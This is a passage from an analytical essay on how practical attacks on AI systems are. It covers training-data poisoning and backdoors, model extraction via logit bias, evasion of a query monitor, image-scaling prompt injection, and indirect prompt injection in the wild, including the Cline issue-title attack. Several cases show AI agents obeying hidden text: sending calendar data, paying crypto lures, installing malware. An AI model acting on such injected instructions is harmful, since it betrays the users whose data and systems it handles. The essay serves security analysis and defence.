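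In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2023), Carlini and colleagues studied image datasets that consist of lists of web addresses. Users of these datasets download the images themselves, often when the list is years old. By then, some of the domain names have expired, and whoever buys them can put anything at the old addresses. The researchers calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either of two large datasets, which is 40,000 images in a dataset of 400 million. They showed that an attacker could get this access, but didn't poison anyone's model.

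In 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to make a language model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The number was about the same for models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Researchers had often assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison. The experiment used laboratory models and a fairly harmless backdoor, and it didn't show that the documents would get past a developer's filters.

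In federated learning, many devices, such as phones, train a model on their own data and send only the resulting updates to a server, which averages them. Shejwalkar and colleagues (2022) argued in *Back to the Drawing Board* that attack papers had assumed far more compromised devices than anyone could control in a production system with millions of users. With realistic numbers, simple defences such as limiting the size of each update kept the damage small.

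The findings are compatible because the attackers have different goals. Shejwalkar and colleagues mainly studied attacks meant to make the whole model less accurate, in which a few malicious updates have to outweigh many benign ones. Almost no ordinary training data counteracts a backdoor with a rare trigger, because ordinary documents don't contain the trigger phrase. The groups that manipulated Google's image results had the same advantage. Poisoning therefore looks more practical for narrow aims than for degrading a whole model.

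Companies may also overestimate how well they have protected their data. In the practitioner survey, 71.6% said outsiders had no access to their training data. But at least 42% of that group took some of the data from public sources, where an outsider might have altered it. Nearly half of all participants fine-tuned models from third parties, so an attacker could also plant a backdoor in one of those models.

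### What access outsiders have

In the same survey, which ran from April to July 2023, the researchers asked practitioners what people outside the company could see or change in one of their AI projects. The researchers then compared the answers with the access that common attacks require.

| Attack | Access it needs | Practitioners who said outsiders had it |
|---|---|---|
| White-box evasion | Model and inputs | 4.1% |
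| Backdoor through the training data | Training data and inputs | 4.7% |
| Black-box evasion | Inputs, without the model | 34.6% |
| Model extraction | Inputs and outputs | 35.3% |
| Membership inference | Inputs and outputs | 37.3% |

White-box access was rare, and three-quarters of participants said that outsiders could not obtain their model. Gmail's use of a published model was unusual. A third of participants, the largest group, said outsiders could submit inputs and see outputs but nothing else. A quarter said outsiders had no access.

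Outsiders who are allowed to query a model often face a limit on the number of queries. Over a third of participants allowed outsiders no queries, about 16% allowed fewer than 100, 13% set a higher limit, and another 16% set no limit. The rest didn't answer. Most attack papers describe attacks that need an intermediate number of queries: between 100 and 1,000 in eight of 11 black-box evasion papers, and between 100 and 100,000 in 25 of 40 extraction papers.

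*Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* describes a mismatch between the query limits that companies set and those that papers study, because so few companies set theirs in the range studied. This somewhat overstates the problem for attackers, because an attack that needs 500 queries also works on a system that allows a million. On the survey's figures, between 24% and 29% of the systems allow enough queries for such an attack. About 45% allow enough for an attack that needs only a handful, so reducing the number of queries helps an attacker but still leaves most systems out of reach.

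These percentages describe opportunities to try an attack, not successful attacks. A system that accepts unlimited queries may still block an account that behaves strangely, and an attacker can buy a car to test its system even if the carmaker allows no queries. The answers are also self-reported, a quarter of participants skipped at least one of the main access questions, and the researchers put the margin of error at around 6%.

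The survey's biggest limitation is probably its date. The researchers didn't send the questionnaire to people who said they worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, and in 2023 few companies had connected a language model to their email or files. An attacker can supply input to an assistant that reads incoming mail by sending an email, and doesn't need an account, the model's parameters or any training data.

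## Implementation flaws and the system around the model

Stickers that fooled a sign recognition model mostly failed on real cars, partly because the cars stored signs they had already detected. In Gmail, misidentifying a file's type was dangerous because other software then sent the file to the wrong scanner. Both outcomes depended on parts of the system outside the model. They support a third view of published attacks, that exploitability depends on the whole system, so the same model can be safe in one product and dangerous in another.

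In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) based this view on attacks they had carried out. Most of them worked at Microsoft, and they had full access to deployed machine learning systems with millions of users. Many of the weaknesses they found were implementation flaws, which are flaws in the code, configuration or interface around a model. Often the fault was in ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models, so making each model more accurate wouldn't fix it. For example, if one model failed to stop an invalid input, the models after it had to process data they were never designed for.

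The rest of the system also hindered attackers. Evtimov and colleagues seldom saw an attack succeed on the first attempt, even when the attacker knew every software component and all the model's parameters. They therefore suggest that a system stop answering after several suspicious inputs. Their experience shows what can go wrong but not how often, because they don't name the products or count the flaws.

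*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) criticises attack papers for assuming access that a real attacker would have to work for. One example is a published attack on software that looks for hospital staff who open patient records without good reason. The attacker is a doctor or nurse who opens extra records to make the improper access look normal. The attack assumes this person has full access to the detection model and knows much of the hospital's access log. Even 30% of the log is about 24,700 accesses a week, while a typical doctor sees around 140 patients in that time.

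That comparison is rough, since staff also open records of patients they don't see in person. But Eykholt and colleagues are probably right that the attack would need help from the hospital's IT staff, who could bypass the detector.

### Facebook's four layers

Facebook's defence against spam shows how a system can block an attack that would defeat its content classifier. Apruzzese and colleagues describe it as a funnel, in which the early layers work quickly and handle the most abuse, while the later ones have more information about each action.

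| Layer | What it examines | What it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | Whether a bot, script or emulator is acting | Mass copying of pages, and rapid queries that test what gets through |
| Access | How the account got permission to post | Fake accounts, stolen accounts and stolen access tokens |
| Activity | What the account does, how fast, and with whom | Spammers, who can't reach their goal by behaving like ordinary users |
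| Application | The content of the post | Nudity, hate speech and gun sales, including posts by real users |

An attacker might get past the automation layer by slowing down a black-box attack's queries and spreading them over many accounts, but would then have to get those accounts past the access layer.

Blocked attackers usually can't tell which layer caught them, partly because each layer may combine several models with hand-written rules, and the layers share information. For instance, if the access layer's evidence against an account is inconclusive, the activity layer may allow that account fewer actions. A separate component then chooses the response, which could be a ban, a deleted post, a test to prove the user is human, or no immediate action.

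This uncertainty can greatly increase the number of attempts an attacker needs. Suppose a spam filter has four layers, and a spammer has five possible disguises for each layer, only one of which works. If each failure revealed which layer blocked the message, the spammer could solve the layers one at a time in at most 17 attempts: four failures per layer, then a success. If failures revealed nothing, the spammer might have to try all 5⁴ = 625 combinations. Real attackers are somewhere in between, because some responses give them a hint.

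The layers are much less useful against someone who doesn't behave like a spammer. A person who posts one compromising picture of an ex-partner by hand, from a genuine account, may pass the first three layers, leaving only the content classifier to stop the post. The classifier's resistance to evasion therefore matters a great deal.

### Detecting the attacker's queries

Eykholt and colleagues tested how well a simple monitor could stop a black-box attack on an adversarially trained image classifier. Without a monitor, the attack succeeded in all 100 trials, after about 72 queries on average. They then added Blacklight, a published detector that compares each query with recent ones and raises an alarm if two are nearly identical. With Blacklight, the attack succeeded in only 13 of 100 trials, because each of its queries is a slightly altered copy of an earlier one.

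The Blacklight monitor raised no false alarms on about 132,000 ordinary images and voice commands, including many photographs of the same landmarks. This suggests that a company could compare queries across all its users without blocking legitimate customers, which would make it harder for an attacker to avoid detection by using many accounts.

However, the detector remembered only the last 50 queries. An attacker could send more than 50 harmless pictures between suspicious ones, and Eykholt and colleagues report that attacks then almost always succeeded. An attack with 15 rounds of queries would need over 700 extra pictures. An attacker who didn't know the limit could guess high, so keeping it secret increases the number of queries but doesn't prevent the attack. Monitoring for similar queries also wouldn't stop a transfer attack, because the attacker can train the substitute model on answers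 to varied, ordinary inputs.

People who hold the system view disagree about how much knowledge to assume an attacker has. Eykholt and colleagues think reviewers reject useful defences because a hypothetical attacker with perfect knowledge could beat them. Evtimov and colleagues advise companies to plan for attackers who know their defences. The Blacklight result gives some support to both positions, because someone who understood the monitor could beat it easily, but it still made the attack slower and more visible.

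### When the system gives the attacker access

The software around a model can also make an attack possible. The researchers mentioned earlier were able to copy Proofpoint's email filter because Proofpoint put the model's scores in the headers of the emails it scanned. Anyone who sent enough emails and read the headers could collect examples for training a substitute.

In the Chinese tax fraud, the criminals used a customised phone that bypassed the camera and fed deepfakes directly to the face recognition app. Eykholt and colleagues add that the app appears to have allowed unlimited attempts without penalty. A limit on attempts, or a way to confirm that the pictures came from a real camera, would have made the fraud harder even without changes to the model.

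Surrounding software can also make a weakness last longer. Evtimov and colleagues saw systems that stored a model's outputs for later use and had to keep the old model running until a new one had produced enough data to replace the stored outputs. An online service can therefore be slow to fix even though its owner controls it. Evtimov and colleagues recommend putting separate defences around the model, because a company can update these without disrupting systems that depend on the model's output.

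### Image scaling

An image-scaling attack uses preprocessing code to replace one picture with another. Many systems shrink large pictures before giving them to a model. Suppose a system reduces a picture from 1,000 × 1,000 pixels to 100 × 100 by the simplest method, nearest-neighbour interpolation, which keeps one pixel from each 10 × 10 block. An attacker who knows which pixels are kept can change only those, 1% of the original, and control every pixel that the model receives.

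A person looking at the large picture may notice only faint specks, while the small version shows something completely different. Apruzzese and colleagues discuss an attack of this kind that fooled an object recognition system even though the model correctly identified the picture it received. Adversarial training wouldn't help, because the model made no mistake to correct.

Other methods of shrinking a picture blend several pixels into one. Bicubic interpolation computes each new pixel from 16 old ones and weights some of them more heavily than others. The attacker can choose the small picture and then calculate which changes to the heavily weighted pixels would produce it.

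*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), from the security company Trail of Bits, describes using image scaling to hide text from users of AI assistants. The researchers took a picture with large dark areas and brightened selected pixels. When the software shrank the picture, the dark areas turned red, revealing black letters that contained a prompt injection. To find out how each product resized pictures, they used test images such as checkerboards and concentric circles, which different resizing methods distort differently.

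In one demonstration, a user gave such a picture to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant. The researchers had connected the assistant to Zapier, a service that links apps, using a default configuration that approved every action automatically. The assistant followed the hidden text and emailed data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker. The researchers also demonstrated image-scaling attacks on Gemini's website, Google Assistant on an Android phone and the Genspark assistant. Vertex AI Studio, another Google product, displayed the harmless full-size picture while the model received the small one.

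Trail of Bits tested production systems but gives no success rates. The calendar theft needed three weaknesses: the resizing hid the text, the model followed instructions in a picture, and the configuration let it act without the user's approval. The researchers recommend limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, or at least showing users exactly what the model will receive. They consider it more important to stop text in a picture from starting a sensitive action without the user's explicit approval, which would also help against other kinds of prompt injection.

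### Recovering a layer of a commercial language model

An interface can leak a model's parameters even when every answer is correct. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) describes the attack on OpenAI mentioned earlier. The attack recovered the last layer of two models through OpenAI's ordinary paid interface, with the company's permission.

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score for how well it would continue the text. Just before the end of this calculation, the model has turned the prompt $p$ into a list of $h$ numbers, called the hidden vector $g(p)$. The last layer is a matrix $W$ with one row for each token, and the scores are

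$$z(p) = W\,g(p)$$

The vocabulary is much larger than $h$. Meta's early LLaMA models, for example, had 32,000 tokens and values of $h$ between 4,096 and 8,192. The scores therefore can't vary freely, and $h$ can be inferred from this constraint.

In a tiny model with $h = 2$ and three tokens, the rows of $W$ might be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The third score is then always the sum of the first two. The hidden vectors (2, 1) and (0, 4) produce the scores (2, 1, 3) and (0, 4, 4), and every other list of scores is a combination of these two. An attacker who sees only scores will never find three linearly independent lists, however many prompts they try, and can conclude that $h$ is 2.

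For a real model, the attacker sends $n$ different prompts and puts each list of scores into a column of a table $Q$. Since every column is $W$ times a hidden vector,

$$Q = WH$$

where $H$ contains the $n$ hidden vectors. The rank of a table is its number of independent directions, and a product can't have a higher rank than either of its factors. $H$ has only $h$ rows, so the rank of $Q$ is at most $h$. Once the attacker has sent more than $h$ prompts, it will almost always be exactly $h$.

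Rounding errors add a little false variation in other directions. The attacker therefore calculates the singular values of $Q$, which measure how much it varies in each independent direction, and sorts them by size. The first $h$ are large and the rest are tiny, so the sharpest relative drop marks $h$. Carlini and colleagues tested this on six public models and were off by at most one on five of them. On the sixth they got 757 instead of 768, because the model effectively used only 757 dimensions.

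The same calculation also yields $W$, up to multiplication by an unknown $h \times h$ matrix. The attacker can't remove this uncertainty with more queries, because different versions of $W$, paired with suitably adjusted hidden vectors, produce identical scores.

### The interface features that allowed it

OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens. A token's log-probability is its score minus an amount, the same for every token, that makes the probabilities add up to one. But the interface also let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens with a "logit bias", for example to keep the output in a required format.

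An attacker could use the bias to see any score. Adding a large bias $B$ to four unlikely tokens pushes them into the top five, next to the token $R$ that was already the most likely. If $y$ stands for the reported log-probabilities, the score of a biased token $i$ relative to $R$ is

$$z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B$$

The model subtracts the same amount from both tokens, so that amount cancels out. One query gives four relative scores, and repeating the query with other tokens gives the rest of the list.

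To find $h$, the attacker needs slightly more than $h$ scores for each of slightly more than $h$ prompts. For $h$ = 2,048, that is about 2,048 × 2,048 ÷ 4, or a million queries. Because these queries were only a few tokens long, finding $h$ for a model of this size cost $2, though needing a million queries would rule out many other attacks.

| OpenAI model | $h$ | Cost of finding $h$ | Cost of the whole layer |
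|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed all five values of $h$ and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. Google's PaLM-2 had the same weakness, and both companies changed their interfaces to prevent the attack or make it more expensive.

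Carlini and colleagues suggest removing the logit bias, replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens, or refusing queries that combine it with log-probabilities. The last option would make the attack about ten times as expensive but wouldn't prevent it. Without log-probabilities, an attacker can raise a token's bias until the model outputs that token, then calculate its score from the bias required. The most precise version of this attack needed 3.7 queries per score, compared with 0.25 when log-probabilities were available.

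The attack was cheap, precise and practical, but an attacker would have gained little from it. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate use for the stolen layer and no obvious way to extract the layer before it. They also asked whether such theft is a greater threat than training an imitation on the model's answers, which was already possible. They said they aimed to show that outsiders could extract any parameters from the largest deployed models.

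### Model files that run code

One of the simplest ways to attack an AI product without involving the model's answers is through the file that contains the model. A model's parameters are numbers, but developers have often saved them in pickle, a Python format that stores instructions for rebuilding an object. Those instructions can call functions that run commands on the computer. A malicious file can therefore take over a machine as soon as someone loads it, before the model has processed any input.

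In 2024 the security company JFrog reported finding about 100 models with harmful code on Hugging Face, a website where people share models. One of them opened a connection that let an outsider control the user's computer. Some of the models may have come from researchers testing the site's defences, so the number of criminal attempts is uncertain.

Companies that fine-tune models from third parties are exposed to this attack as well as to backdoors. An attacker who can get a company to load a file would often gain more from running code than from a backdoor, since code can steal passwords and data and also change the model. This attack is also easier to prevent than a backdoor. The safetensors format stores a model's weights without executable code, and in 2025 PyTorch, the most widely used machine learning library, began refusing by default to load arbitrary objects from model files.

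### AI tools on the list of exploited flaws

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a list of software flaws that attackers have used. According to news reports, by early September 2026 the list had well over a thousand flaws, including at least five in AI tools. Three were in Langflow, which developers use to build AI agents. One was in n8n, which connects apps and AI models in automated workflows, and one was in LiteLLM, which passes requests to different companies' models.

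The number depends on what counts as an AI tool. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) groups LiteLLM with Kestra, a general automation tool, and Starlette, a web framework that many AI services use but that isn't specific to machine learning.

CISA added the first Langflow flaw to its vulnerability list in May 2025. According to SC Media's *Critical 9.8 Langflow RCE bug added to CISA vulnerability list*, attackers had used it to take control of machines and mine cryptocurrency. A researcher examining the fix then found the same kind of weakness elsewhere in the program. Help Net Security's *CISA sounds alarm on Langflow RCE, Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) reports that attackers began exploiting this second flaw within 20 hours of a detailed public warning, although nobody had published attack code. The attackers stole keys and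 passwords that gave access to connected databases.

The third flaw, listed in August 2026, let outsiders run any code on a default installation without logging in. *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (Arghire, 2026) reported that attackers were using another flaw by September. None of these attacks required knowing which model Langflow was running.

Ordinary precautions can stop such attacks. The Hacker News' *CISA Flags Langflow RCE, Tomcat, and N-central Flaws as Actively Exploited* (2026) describes a hacker in China who used an AI agent to look for weaknesses in more than 460 targets. The target's restrictive configuration blocked the agent's attempts to exploit a Langflow flaw, so the agent searched for other flaws, including some in n8n. Many owners don't take such precautions. CISA listed its first n8n flaw in March 2026, three months after n8n had patched it.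 At that time, over 24,700 unpatched installations were still reachable from the internet, according to a count cited in The Hacker News' *CISA Flags Actively Exploited n8n RCE Bug as 24,700 Instances Remain Exposed* (2026).

AI tools may be no more likely to be attacked than other software. Expel's *The AI CVE exploitation evidence story headlines are scarier than reality* gives figures for eight AI tools that total 638 published flaws, 27 of which have evidence of exploitation. That is about 4%, close to the 6% for software in general. However, seven of the eight tools have exactly three exploited flaws each, which suggests that Expel may have stopped counting at three.

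### Traffic patterns that reveal a topic

A side channel leaks information through a system's physical or timing behaviour instead of its intended output. Chatbots usually send an answer in small pieces as the model produces it. Encryption hides the words, but anyone who can watch the connection, such as an internet provider, can still see the size and timing of each piece.

Microsoft researchers showed in *Whisper Leak* (2025) that encrypted traffic can reveal the subject of a conversation with a language model. They recorded traffic from 28 models while asking about money laundering or unrelated subjects, then trained a classifier to tell the two apart. The classifier was nearly perfect for many of the models. The researchers estimated that if one conversation in 10,000 was about money laundering, an observer could find 5% to 20% of those conversations for many of the models without any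 false alarms.

This attack would interest a government looking for dissidents more than a thief, who could rarely watch so many connections. OpenAI, Microsoft and other providers could respond without retraining a model. They disguised the traffic, for instance by adding text of random length to each piece.

### Why the label affects budgets

Whether these are attacks on machine learning or ordinary security failures depends partly on what the model did and what would have stopped the attack.

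| Attack | What the model did | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt hidden by image scaling | Obeyed text that the user couldn't see | A preview of the resized picture, and approval for sensitive actions |
| Recovery of the last layer | Answered correctly | Limits on the logit bias |
| Malicious model file | Nothing; the code ran first | A file format that stores only numbers |
| Langflow flaws | Nothing relevant | Repairs, passwords and keeping the tool off the public internet |
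| Traffic analysis | Answered correctly | Disguising the size and timing of the pieces |

Only the hidden prompt exploits a weakness in the model's own behaviour, and a change to the system can prevent even that theft. The recovery of the last layer is harder to classify, because its mathematics applies only to models with a particular structure, but the attacker also needed a convenient interface to use it. The malicious files and Langflow flaws are ordinary security failures in AI products. Cryptographers similarly distinguish a weak cipher from faulty code around a sound one.

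A company that records a Langflow break-in as an "AI attack" might respond by buying a prompt filter or a more robust model, neither of which would have kept the intruder out. Some practitioners in the 2022 survey seem to have similarly confused attacks on the surrounding software with attacks on the model.

The opposite mistake is to leave the security of AI tools to the IT department without telling it that the tools exist. A security team can't patch a copy of Langflow if it doesn't know that a data scientist installed it for an experiment. Some incidents need expertise in both machine learning and IT security, such as the Cline incident, in which a prompt injection was one step towards a compromised software release.

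Suppose incidents with AI products cost a company $1 million a year, $800,000 from ordinary flaws and $200,000 from fooled models. For $100,000, the company can halve either loss. Fixing ordinary flaws would save $400,000, while making the models more robust would save $100,000 and only break even. If the company wrongly records half of the ordinary losses as attacks on models, it will attribute $400,000 to ordinary flaws and $600,000 to fooled models, and will mistakenly spend the money on making the models more robust.

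These figures are invented, and the right choice would change as the company made progress. After two successful rounds of repairs to ordinary flaws, those flaws would cost $200,000 a year, the same as fooled models, and spending the next $100,000 on either problem would save the same amount.

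## Prompt injection, from research papers to real attacks

Prompt injection avoids the access problems that stop most published attacks, because companies now connect language models to inboxes, web browsers and code repositories that receive text from anyone. This makes it a good test of what criminals do with a published attack when access is not an obstacle.

### One channel for instructions and data

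When someone asks an AI assistant to summarise the day's email, the software around the model joins the operator's instructions, the user's request and the emails into one input, and the model predicts a continuation from all of it. The software can mark where each email begins and ends, but the marks are part of the same input, and the model has learned to take them into account only most of the time. If an email contains a sentence worded as an instruction, the model may act on it.

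Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an attack on programs that build database commands by pasting in a visitor's text. A visitor who types a fragment of command language can change what the database does. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately. A language model, however, receives its instructions and the emails through the same input. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, considers this a key cause of the weakness.

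One defense against prompt injection, called spotlighting, labels untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart from trusted text. Developers also train models to give the operator's instructions priority over anything in a document. These measures make a model less likely to obey injected instructions, but they don't guarantee that it won't.

Prompt injection became widely known in September 2022, when Riley Goodside posted examples on Twitter that made GPT-3 ignore its instructions. The programmer Simon Willison named it after SQL injection the same month. Preamble, a security company, says it had privately reported the problem to OpenAI that May. In Goodside's examples the attacker was the user, so the worst result was usually an embarrassing answer. In February 2023 Kai Greshake and colleagues described the indirect form, in which the attacker targets somebody else's assistant.

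Besides access, indirect prompt injection easily meets two of the other conditions that stop many attacks. The attacker writes ordinary text, which the model is built to read, so the attack doesn't depend on impossible feature values. Preprocessing often helps the attacker, because software that extracts the text of a web page may include passages that the page's design hides from people. For a long time attackers had little to gain, because an assistant that could only write summaries held little worth stealing and had no way to send it anywhere.

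The attack also takes little skill. In Unit 42's data on web pages that contained injections, 85.2% of the techniques for getting a model to comply were social engineering, such as claiming special authority or presenting the request as a security update. Nearly 38% of the injections were in visible text. Anyone who can write a phishing email could write most of these injections. However, the figures count attempts, and a well-defended model might resist all of them.

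### What Google found on the public web

In April 2026 Google published the results of a search for real injections. Its researchers first looked for well-known injection phrases in Common Crawl, a public archive that takes a snapshot of 2 to 3 billion web pages each month. They then used Google's Gemini model to assess the purpose of each suspicious passage and whether it fit the rest of the page, and people reviewed what was left. The later steps were necessary because most of the matches came from research papers, blog posts and security articles that quoted injections to explain them.

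Most of the genuine injections were pranks, attempts to influence what AI assistants say about a site or business, or requests that AI agents stay away. Some site owners wanted assistants to change their tone, and others to add context to a summary. Many sites told AI agents not to visit, but one tried to lure them to a page that never finishes loading. The researchers found a few attempts to steal data, and their example was a site owner's experiment. Other pages told agents to delete all the files on the user's computer, which Google thought unlikely to work.

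By then researchers had published working methods for getting an assistant to send private data to an attacker. Google saw no significant use of them and concluded that attackers had not yet adopted this research at scale. This supports the sceptics, because the methods were public and attackers could have copied the text with almost no effort.

But the search was better suited to finding crude attacks than careful ones. The first step would have missed an attacker who avoided the well-known phrases. Common Crawl also excludes most social media, and it doesn't contain email or private documents, where an attacker targeting a particular victim would put the injection. The phishing study had a similar bias towards visible tricks.

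Google repeated the scan on several snapshots and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. At that rate, the number would triple in a year. But Google doesn't give the counts, so the increase could be from 50 pages to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. Some of the new pages may also be more experiments.

### What two security companies found

Forcepoint, which sells security products, published ten examples in the same week as Google. In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, Sewani calls them proof that attackers are using the method. One page contained complete instructions for sending $5,000 through PayPal. Another contained a command for agents to delete what looks like a backup directory, and a third contained a request for donations through a payment link.

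Several of the others are hard to take seriously. The owner of one site wanted AI summaries to credit him by name and mention cows repeatedly. Another page told assistants to refuse questions on copyright grounds and write a poem about corn instead. A page that asked for a secret API key also mentioned a "flag", the name for the hidden secret in hacking contests, so it may have been part of a puzzle. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* also called several of the examples fairly innocuous.

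Sewani thinks similar wording on several sites points to organised tools. It could also mean that site owners copied a joke from one another. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, which also sells protection against these attacks, reported 12 cases in March 2026, along with a more elaborate one that it had first described in December 2025. In that case, a scam advertisement for "military glasses" led to a page with 24 hidden injections meant to persuade an AI reviewer to approve the advertisement. The scammer had shrunk some of the text to zero size, moved some off the screen, and encoded or translated the rest, presumably hoping that at least one version would work.

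The page took real work to build, and approval would have been worth money. Unit 42 calls it the first real-world bypass of an AI ad review, but also says it knows of no confirmed case of such an attack succeeding against a deployed reviewer. The page therefore counts as an attempt in the wild on the five-level scale.

Unit 42's severity ratings need similar care because they reflect what an injection is meant to do, not whether it could work. Unit 42 rates a hidden instruction for an AI to delete its database as critical, even on a page that no database agent is likely to visit. Data destruction made up 14.2% of the aims that Unit 42 recorded. The largest category, at 28.6%, was making an assistant produce irrelevant output. Attempts to get past content moderation, such as the glasses advertisement, made up 9.5% according to the text and 5.5% according to a chart.

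The two companies' counts also overlap. Both include the site with the $5,000 PayPal request, so adding them would count that site twice. Neither company showed that any of the pages had cost anyone money.

### Campaigns aimed at payments and developers

Later reports describe attackers with a clearer plan for making money. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) covers two campaigns found by Zscaler, another security company. In both, the attackers first pushed their pages up the search rankings so that agents would find them.

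One page imitated the documentation of a Python programming library. Hidden text told coding agents that they needed a $3 licence key to fix an error and explained how to pay for it in cryptocurrency. The other page imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and told agents to treat it as the official site.

Zscaler tested both pages with its own agent, running on 26 models. Four made the $3 payment. Two others, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged the fake DeBank site legitimate, but only when the researchers gave them no trusted page to compare it with. These results come from Zscaler's test environment, and its agent may have had fewer safeguards than a commercial product.

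If the same share of visiting agents paid in practice, about 15%, the attackers would need roughly 2,200 visits from agents with access to a cryptocurrency wallet to earn $1,000. That is a lot of visits for one obscure page, but the page also tried to scam human developers, so adding the hidden text took almost no extra effort.

In *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, Underhill reported in August 2026 that criminals were developing tools for attacking AI agents through indirect prompt injection. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* describes an attack on a real computer. The company Forever Security found a file in a customer's downloads folder that looked like ordinary engineering notes but instructed coding agents to install malware and send out the tokens that keep a user logged in.

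Forever Security says it stopped the attack before it did meaningful damage. It couldn't establish how the file got there, but suspects that a compromised website placed it through the browser. The company reproduced the attack with OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. These agents look for instruction files by design, so neither developer had a programming error to fix. The case is much closer to a working crime than a request for poems about corn, though the only evidence for it is one vendor's account.

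### The Cline attack

The best-documented real attack is on Cline, an AI coding assistant with more than five million installations. Its developers keep their code on GitHub, where any user can report a problem by opening an "issue". On 21 December 2025 they added an agent based on Anthropic's Claude to read and respond to new issues. Any GitHub user could trigger the agent, the issue's title went straight into its prompt, and it could run commands on the machine it ran on.

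Adnan Khan, a security researcher, realised that an outsider could use a title to take control of that machine and eventually publish fake versions of Cline. In *Clinejection* (2026), Khan writes that he reported this privately on 1 January and tried three more times to reach the company. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes.

The developers then replaced the tokens that allow a program to publish new versions. According to Cline's own *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), they deleted the wrong token for npm, the main public collection of JavaScript packages. The exposed token still worked, and the npm page they used to check their work didn't list it.

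At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. StepSecurity, a company that monitors npm, detected the release 14 minutes later, based on the time in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 a.m. and withdrew support for the unauthorized one at 11:30, about eight hours after its release. The release did not affect Cline's code editor extensions, which have far more users.

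StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. That figure is plausible because the package normally had about 90,000 downloads a week, or about 4,300 in eight hours. Some downloads would have come from automated systems, so the number of people affected was probably lower.

The unauthorized version differed from the previous one only in its version number and an added line that installed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. Rizwan calls this payload benign and reports that no user data was taken. OSV's *MAL-2026-1380* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, still classifies the Cline package as malicious code. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) points out that OpenClaw can run commands and read files, so an attacker who could send it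 messages would control the computer. Snyk adds that nobody used it that way in this case.

### When the attacker got in

Snyk, a security company that works with Cline, wrote that an unknown person exploited the flaw eight days after Khan's disclosure. The injection itself can't have happened then, because the vulnerable agent no longer existed, so the attacker must have obtained the token earlier.

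*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) reports that Michael Bargury searched a public archive of GitHub activity and found an issue with a prompt injection in its title, opened almost two weeks before the disclosure. The account that opened it was called "glthub-actions", spelled with an L to resemble an official GitHub account.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 January | Khan reports the flaw to Cline privately |
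| 2 January | Khan's test injections are visible in his public copy of Cline's repository |
| 27 January, 10:51 p.m. Eastern (28 January in UTC) | The unknown account opens the issue in Cline's real repository, and closes it five minutes later |
| 31 January to 3 February | Cline's nightly builds fail in a way that suggests tampering |
| 9 February | Khan publishes; Cline removes the agent but leaves one exposed token active |
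| 10 February | Khan receives an anonymous email from someone claiming to have working Cline credentials |
| 17 February | Someone publishes the unauthorized version |

The injection happened on 27 January, the date Bargury gives for the theft of the credentials. To steal them, the attacker still had to wait for a nightly build, which had access to the tokens and ran at about 2 a.m. UTC. That night's build had already started when the issue appeared, so the first opportunity was on 29 January. The build failures suggest that the theft happened by 3 February. The injection and probably the theft therefore came before disclosure, and the unauthorized release came after it.

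The attacker probably learned the method from Khan's tests, though not from his article. The injection used the same invented package name as the tests, and Khan confirmed that his test repository had been public. Bargury suspects the attacker was a bug hunter trying to prove a point, because the payload was mild and the same account had just been probing a test repository that the software company New Relic had set up for bug hunters. This is a reasonable guess, but the attacker is anonymous. The evidence connecting the account to the February release is also circumstantial, though nobody has proposed a better explanation.

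This was an attack in the wild even if the attacker was a bug hunter, because Cline hadn't agreed to it and thousands of downloads included software that nobody had asked for. It reached the fifth level of evidence, although the harm was small.

### What the injection did and what the build configuration did

The injection let the attacker run code on a temporary machine that could read Cline's code but not change it. The publishing tokens were elsewhere. To reach them, the attacker needed GitHub's cache, which stores files so that later jobs don't have to download them again.

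The agent's job and the nightly build shared one cache. A job can't overwrite files in it, but GitHub deletes the least recently used files when the cache exceeds 10 gigabytes. An attacker can therefore fill the cache with junk until the genuine files are deleted, then store malicious files under the same names. The nightly build loads those files and runs the attacker's code, which can access the publishing tokens. Khan had already released a tool that automates this.

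| Step | What made it possible |
|---|---|
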